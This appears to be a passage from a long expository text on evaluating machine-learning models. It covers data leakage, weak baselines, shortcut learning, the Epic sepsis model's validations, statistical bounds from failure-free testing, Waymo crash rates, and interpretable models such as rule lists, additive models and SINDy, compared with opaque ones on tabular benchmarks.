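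In another type, the model has an input it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. In the remaining three types, the test data differ from the cases the researchers make claims about. The test data may be older than the training data even though the model is meant to forecast, come from the same people as the training data (as with the bars), or come from an unrepresentative place or group.

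In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The proportion of papers with pitfalls varies widely between reviews. Reviewers found them in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions and other legal outcomes, in 39 of 50 in one review of radiology, and in 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging. These figures don't give an overall error rate, because the papers aren't a random sample of scientific research. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Because the count is cumulative, it also can't show whether researchers now make these mistakes less often.

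To see how much leakage can matter, Kapoor and Narayanan reran studies that forecast civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, far outperformed logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. In another, they had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

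Leakage also inflates the scores of simple models, so it is not by itself an argument against opaque ones. But people have another chance to catch it when they can read the model. A doctor who reads a short scoring formula will notice that it adds points for blood-pressure pills, but is unlikely to notice this among a million weights.

### Weak baselines

A test can also favor a new model by comparing its speed with that of a conventional solver run at higher accuracy. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds to calculate a two-dimensional flow with an error of 0.01 percent, and a network takes 1 second with an error of 1 percent. The network is a hundred times faster in this comparison, but the solver would also run faster if its user accepted an error of 1 percent. If the solver is second-order, a mesh ten times coarser gives a hundred times the error. The coarser mesh has a hundredth as many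 cells and typically needs a tenth as many time steps, so the solver takes 0.1 seconds and is ten times faster than the network at the same accuracy.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how often researchers make such comparisons. They searched for every article that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluid flow and compared its speed with a standard method's. They left out physics-informed networks because researchers already knew that standard methods beat these at ordinary forward problems. They counted a comparison as fair only if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard method was efficient for that problem.

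McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. Sixty of those (79 percent) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the learned solver.

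McGreivy and Hakim chose those ten partly because they could reproduce them, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also used their own judgement of which methods count as efficient, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Even so, the result undermines the common assumption that networks have already overtaken conventional solvers. Only four of the 82 articles reported that machine learning did worse, which they take as one sign that negative results go unpublished.

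### A network that recognised the hospital

Even when the data are clean and a network is compared with a fair rival, it may get the right answers for a reason that holds only in its test data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The best-known medical example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, who trained networks on about 158,000 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University.

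Pneumonia was present in about 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1 percent of the NIH images. When the researchers pooled the two sets, a network could therefore predict pneumonia much better by identifying the source of each image. A network trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images. Scanners, image processing and the metal markers that technicians place in the picture all differ between hospitals.

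The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A rule based only on an image's source, which gave every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image, reached 0.86. The pneumonia network reached 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana.

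That drop alone could have other causes, such as different patients, so the researchers resampled the data to make pneumonia either equally common at both sources or ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two sources. With the tenfold difference, its score on new images from those sources rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was partly using the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. A random split of the pooled images would not have revealed this, because the shortcut works as well on the test images as on the training images.

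### The Epic sepsis model

Testing a model at a new site is called external validation. The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when hospitals install a model without it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier to many American hospitals, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

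*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from late 2018 to late 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. About one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 percent of the total. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

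Part of the gap between the two evaluations came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepted Epic's analysis itself but objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7 percent of cases at two county emergency departments in 2023, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

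The first version was a penalised logistic regression, so a neural network did not cause these problems. People can easily read a model of that form, but Epic kept the details proprietary. A readable form does not protect a model from bad labels or from inputs that arrive too late, at least when outsiders cannot see them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it prospectively on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The old version, running silently alongside it, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Replacing a bad model and tuning the new one locally clearly helped.

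The results still varied a lot between hospitals. To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At these thresholds, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis developed it in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the researchers had to exclude them because the model gives no reliable score that early. Clinicians also saw the alerts during the study, which may have changed when they ordered the tests and antibiotics that define sepsis in the records.

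Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that last problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. On 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, the same predictions had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The mix of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission. Sepsis is very rare among those patients, so the model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis. Under the definition used for training, the AUC fell from 0.89 across all encounters to 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, the harder group to rank and the only one of the two that a ward doctor treats.

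These failures persist in milder form. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, reports that the second version gives six false alerts for every true one. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using that version and more than 100 were still using the first. None of the evaluations shows whether the alerts save lives.

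### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the test cases do come from the conditions of use, and the model passes every one. How confident can we be that it will not fail?

If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

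(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for cars, this means that if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent. To conclude that, the tester would also need to estimate how likely different failure rates were before the trials.

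The table applies the bound to three targets.

| Target | Clean exposure needed | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 trials | 2,995 trials | Days or weeks for many models |
| One death per 92 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | One machine running for about 342,000 years |

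The second row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), which used the average death rate on American roads. Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that driverless cars are at least as safe as that average. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate their death rate to within 20 percent. The random error in a count of N deaths is about √N, so a 95 percent margin of 20 percent requires 1.96/√N = 0.2, or N ≈ 96. At one death per 92 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles.

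A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim from 3/p to about 4.74/p, which for road deaths means 436 million miles.

### One failure in a billion hours

The third row matters because aviation authorities require some critical equipment in airliners to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. In 1993, two papers examined whether anyone could show that software meets this standard. Both concern ordinary programs, but their statistics apply to any system tested from the outside.

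In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explain why software has a failure rate even though it does not wear out. A program handles any given input correctly or incorrectly, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures do too. The same reasoning holds for a trained network. They then consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait over a million years on average to see it fail once, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

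Developers usually fix a program when it fails, so Butler and Finelli asked whether the pattern of improvement could replace some of the testing. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it. By this estimate, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data, and engineers distrust that kind of extrapolation in a model.

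Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows as a program is tested and repaired. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so developers remove them first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. In records from a command and control system, the total running time in tests rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

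Tests can sometimes run much faster than real life. If a system makes one decision an hour and a computer can test a decision in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 31.7 years on one computer. A thousand computers would need less than twelve days. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so a single computer working at that speed could not test them faster than real life. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. For a network that interprets camera images, a billion simulated images establish little about rare real ones unless somebody can show that the simulator produces the rare images in the right proportions.

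Not everyone shares this pessimism. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Ashmore accepts that quantification will not be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini object only to the idea that they had set a universal limit. They write that how much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, and that a nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code.

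### What understanding adds to a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. If every rate seems equally likely beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 99 percent chance of surviving a ten-hour flight, but only a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. For the probability of failure in the next hour to be as low as one in a billion, the system must already have run for about a billion hours without a failure.

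Engineers usually have some evidence about a system's reliability before they test it. The design may be simple, they may have proved parts of it correct, or similar designs may have worked for decades. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with the test record. An assessor states only what the prior evidence supports, for example "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Infinitely many probability distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

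In the simplest case, the assessor has a prior confidence c that the system has no relevant fault at all. The least favourable assumption about the remaining probability is that the failure rate lies just above the target p. By Bayes's theorem, the confidence after n clean trials is

c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Setting this to 95 percent gives the number of clean trials, n ≈ ln(19(1 − c)/c)/p. The values of n for the targets in the table above are as follows.

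| Prior confidence in the design | Clean miles, for the road-death target | Clean hours, for one failure in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 270 million | 2.9 billion |
| 80 percent | 143 million | 1.6 billion |
| 90 percent | 69 million | 750 million |
| 95 percent | none | none |

The calculation hardly changes if an assessor has prior confidence in a low failure rate instead of a perfect design. This matters because nobody would claim that a driverless car can never be involved in a death. An assessor who is 90 percent confident in a rate ten times better than the target needs 76 million failure-free miles, instead of 69 million for a perfect design. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore concludes that high prior confidence could make the testing of driverless cars feasible.

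In the last column, an aircraft system would need 750 million failure-free hours even with 90 percent prior confidence. For targets this strict, almost all of the confidence has to exist before testing starts. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on this "probability of perfection" than they had in 1993. Evidence that a design contains no faults supports a claim over any length of use, because a faultless program won't fail however long it runs. Good practice and proofs can supply such evidence, though Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

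The strongest reason for wanting to understand a model is that someone who knows why a design works can claim more from the same test record. A typical neural network gives little basis for such prior confidence. Its developers expect it to make some mistakes, so its probability of perfection is close to zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that the earlier conservative methods assumed a record with no failures, as in nuclear protection systems, whereas AI systems do fail in operation, and it extends the method to records with failures. But the extended method still requires a basis for prior confidence in a low failure rate, and the sepsis model shows that test scores from one site alone may be a weak basis.

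### The record of driverless cars

One way to get more evidence is to keep driving. In 2016, driving 275 million miles was expected to take a fleet of 100 cars more than a decade. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Weather forecasters collect such evidence faster because they can check their predictions every day, but few safety-critical systems have a record as large as Waymo's.

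Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its own crash data come from the reports that American operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The human figures come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Some districts are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human rates by where its cars drive. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

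The comparison requires two further adjustments. First, Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile in both groups, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles of all human drivers would have made people look almost twice as safe as they are, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Second, Waymo adjusts for crashes that human drivers never report. It assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate accordingly, but it does not correct the other outcomes for underreporting.

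| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |

These differences are too large to be luck. The last row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even its upper end is less than a sixth of 58. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 88 in rear-end collisions, compared with 169.

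Waymo does this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it publishes the crash list, the mileage and the method, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the surface streets of these cities.

Waymo's mileage is not yet enough to support a claim about deaths. At the national average of one death per 92 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the zero-failure bound would be one death per 91 million miles, just short of showing that they match the average. Waymo says its mileage is too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it gives no separate figure for them. The national average is also a rough comparison because it includes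 freeways and rural roads.

The record also doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways or in snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates. The average driver is a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its system with an attentive, sober driver in simulations, but can't do so with crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel.

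The method also works better for cars than it would for aircraft. Human drivers have injury crashes often enough that a large improvement shows up within a few million miles. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting a target of one failure per billion hours would have about a 0.1 probability of even one such failure in 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of what the bound requires, and passengers would bear the risk while the evidence was collected.

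Finally, Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines many software releases, because splitting it would leave too few miles for each. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much worse it can make a program. This warning applies more strongly to retraining a network, which can change its behaviour everywhere at once. Miles driven by earlier releases count as evidence for the latest one only if there are grounds to believe it is no worse. Waymo therefore evaluates every new release separately before its cars use it on the road.

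## Models that people can read

A design needs less testing when people already have confidence in it, and one way to get that confidence is to train a model that people can check line by line. The developer still fits the model to data but restricts it to a form such as a few if-then rules, a sum of curves or a short equation. People disagree about how much this restriction reduces accuracy.

### Rules and points

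Most methods for building readable models minimise the sum of a prediction error and a penalty on complexity. For a model f that answers yes or no, Rudin uses the objective

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ · size(f)

where size(f) might be the number of rules and λ is the price of adding one. Suppose a list of three rules gets 330 of 1,000 cases wrong and a list of twenty gets 300 wrong. With λ = 0.01, the short list costs 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36 and the long one 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so the method picks the short one. With λ = 0.001, the costs are 0.333 and 0.320, and it picks the long one. By choosing λ, the developer decides how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

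The hard part is finding the best list, because there are far too many to try. Older programs add whichever condition helps most at each step, and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do as well. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without trying them. On records from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to find the best list for predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years:

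1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply this list and dispute its rules. A defence lawyer will quickly notice that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no earlier offences.

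A scoring system is another short model of this kind. It adds and subtracts whole-number points for a handful of facts and converts the total into a probability. Doctors use hundreds of them, mostly written by hand. To learn one from data, a program can minimise the logistic regression loss plus a penalty of λ for each fact used, allowing only whole numbers from −10 to 10 as points. With 20 possible facts, there are 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, combinations of points. Developers can fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but this tends to lose accuracy. According to Rudin, a specialised algorithm called RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly the best combination within minutes for a moderate number of facts. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to do this by hand.

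### Sums of curves

Rules and points handle smooth effects badly, since risk doesn't jump on someone's 21st birthday. A generalised additive model gives each input a curve of its own and adds up their heights:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve learned from the data. The function g converts the expected outcome to a suitable scale, usually the logarithm of the odds for a yes-or-no question. A reader can plot every curve and see exactly how much each input added to any prediction.

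An additive model trained on logarithms could recover the beam formula, because taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum of one term per input. An engineer would recognise the slope of 3 for length as its exponent in the formula. Without logarithms the model would fail, because the effect of a longer bar depends on the load, the stiffness and the cross-section, and a separate curve for length can't express that. More generally, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many inputs.

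Developers can add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as contour maps. The best-known model of this type is the explainable boosting machine (EBM) from Microsoft Research. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the contour maps such methods learn are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike limits each map to a simple hill shape and reports accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six datasets, and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs.

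### Equations from data

A readable model of a system that changes over time can be an equation of motion. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a method that assumes only a few terms govern the system. The user supplies a list of candidate terms, and the method looks for the fewest that reproduce the measurements.

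Suppose a student films a falling ball and measures its speed v many times, up to 12 metres per second. Differences between successive speeds give the acceleration. With the candidates 1, v and v², an ordinary least-squares fit might return

dv/dt = 9.78 + 0.006v − 0.0205v²

At 10 metres per second, the middle term contributes only 0.06, while the last contributes −2.05. The method drops terms that contribute less than some threshold, then fits the rest again:

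dv/dt = 9.8 − 0.02v²

The student can recognise 9.8 as the acceleration due to gravity and the other term as air resistance that grows with the square of the speed. The student can also use the equation to predict what happens outside the data. The ball stops accelerating when 0.02v² = 9.8, so its terminal speed is √490, or about 22 metres per second. The student can test this prediction by dropping the ball from higher up.

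A ReLU network trained on the same measurements would probably continue the acceleration curve beyond 12 metres per second as a straight line, which reaches zero at about 26 metres per second. Unlike the network, the equation also suggests a test with a different ball. Air resistance slows a heavier ball less, so a ball of the same size but twice the mass should have a coefficient of 0.01 and a terminal speed of about 31 metres per second.

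The result depends on the list of candidates. If the student had offered only 1 and v, the best fit would have been roughly 10.3 − 0.24v. This equation is wrong, though it is as easy to read as the right one. It stays within 0.5 of the true acceleration over the measured range but puts the terminal speed at 43 metres per second. Being able to read it still helps, because a student who knows that gravity is 9.8 will wonder why the fit gives 10.3.

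Noise is another difficulty. If the student measures the speed every hundredth of a second with an error of 0.01 metres per second, the acceleration calculated from two successive readings is off by about 1.4 metres per second squared. The student therefore has to smooth the data first.

Symbolic regression builds formulas out of operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots, rather than choosing from a fixed list of candidates. It changes and recombines these formulas and keeps those that are both short and accurate. It can find forms that nobody thought to list, but it has many more formulas to search. *Physics-Informed and Data-Driven Discovery of Governing Equations for Complex Phenomena* (2023) describes SINDy as an improvement on the original version of symbolic regression.

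### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions rather than opaque ones with post hoc explanations, which Rudin considers unreliable. To support this, Rudin first claims that complex models often predict no better than simple ones on structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning like age or income.

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, with the list from CORELS. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the list uses only age, prior offences and sex. On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. A longer form is also more likely to contain clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

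COMPAS is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin accepts that it would probably be readable if published. The comparison therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy from a secret questionnaire, but it doesn't test whether a large learned model would predict better. On that question, Rudin cites studies in which standard machine learning methods and readable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

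In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of who would default on a loan and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable additive model and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, the readable and opaque models were equally accurate.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call the collection of them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the definition

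R = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept. Some tolerance is reasonable, because the data can't separate models that are very close. If the best model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, chance alone moves that count by about √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9.5.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, proves that, under certain assumptions, a model from a simpler class is about as accurate as the best complex one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the idea geometrically, treating each model as a point and placing models with similar predictions close together. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, then any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. If four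 such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a simple model of similar accuracy always exists. This is plausible for tables with a dozen meaningful columns, but much less so for photographs. The set of similarly accurate models also has to be large. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin attributes large sets to noise in the world. That explanation fits the examples, since nobody can predict arrests or loan defaults precisely. It also suggests that the argument is weakest where the right answer is nearly certain given the input, as when a network identifies a bird in a clear photograph.

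*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends that developers start by running several very different algorithms on the data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

### The asthma rule

Finally, Rudin argues that people can debug a readable model. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

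*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical case that shows how serious the mistakes can be. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a program that learned rules from the same records had produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

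Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk. The researchers chose logistic regression over the more accurate neural networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

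Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pairwise terms on pneumonia data. It also learned the asthma pattern, but this time as a visible, separate term that doctors could recognise and remove. The model was about as accurate as the opaque methods the researchers compared it with.

Testing on held-out records would not have caught the problem, because asthma patients had a lower death rate in those records too. But the doctors noticed the rule only because it contradicted what they knew, and they could easily have missed a false pattern that looked medically plausible. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another method for learning readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts, and that nobody should treat them as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless experts have validated them.

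Another risk is picking the wrong readable model from the Rashomon set. *Can we Agree?* points out that models with nearly the same accuracy may base their predictions on different inputs. One might predict deaths from blood pressure and another from kidney function. Both would be readable, but the data would give no reason to believe one account of the disease over the other.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The effect of either rule would depend on how often interpretable models match opaque ones in accuracy.

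### Accuracy on tables of data

The most useful current evidence comes from *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. Models get an Elo rating, as in chess, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for each one it loses.

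In 2025 the main competitors were neural networks and boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Foundation models for tables have since taken the lead. Developers pretrain these networks on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A user then supplies a table of labelled cases along with new ones, and the network predicts the missing labels without further training.

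*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from October 2026. The table shows four of its 99 entries. The last column gives what TabArena calls improvability, which evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset.

| Model | Can people read it? | Elo rating | Improvability |
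|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | No | 1,957 | 4 percent |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | No | 1,410 | 17 percent |
| EBM, an additive model | Largely | 1,254 | 21 percent |
| Linear model | If it has few terms | 988 | 34 percent |

By these ratings, the EBM should beat LightGBM on about 29 percent of datasets, but Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2 percent. The ratings count every win, however small the margin. If the best model on a medical dataset had an AUC of 0.90, and the error were 1 minus the AUC, Kumo-Tabular's improvability of 4 percent would correspond to an AUC of about 0.896, LightGBM's 17 percent to about 0.880, and the EBM's 21 percent to about 0.873.

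Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which were among the strongest opaque models for tabular data when Rudin made it. It holds up less well against the newest foundation models, though the loss in performance is still modest in absolute terms. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a similar loss in a direct comparison, with an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one, and describes the loss as real. A bank with millions of loans might not accept that loss, but a hospital might, because a readable model could help it find another rule like the asthma one.

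The type of prediction also matters. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost, another set of boosted trees. This is roughly true on the 38 TabArena datasets that involve choosing a category, where the EBM is rated 1,302 and XGBoost 1,365. On the 13 that involve predicting a number, XGBoost leads by almost 300 points. Engineers predicting a stress or a temperature therefore stand to lose more accuracy by using an EBM instead of XGBoost than judges who need a yes-or-no prediction.

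Three features of TabArena limit its value as a test of Rudin's argument. First, it takes each dataset as it is, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better-designed inputs could change the ranking. Rudin objects to this kind of comparison because a developer who can read a model can use it to improve the data. Second, the EBM entry in the table combines several tuned versions, which makes it harder to read than a single model. With default settings, the EBM's rating is 1,192. Third, the 99 entries include no short rule lists or scoring systems, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy the most readable models lose.

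TabArena also splits its data at random, although a hospital needs predictions for next year's patients. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which includes tests on later dates or on groups absent from the training data. The top foundation model leads LightGBM by 279 points on BeyondArena and by 547 on TabArena. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best on the later-date and new-group tests, though its own foundation model comes close. BeyondArena does not include the EBM, so its results don't show whether changing conditions hurt additive models more or less than others.

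Results on individual medical datasets vary too. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), an older foundation model, TabPFNv2, scored higher than XGBoost on datasets for diabetes and heart disease, but about 0.05 lower on two large intensive care datasets. A developer choosing a model for one hospital should therefore compare the candidates on that hospital's data.

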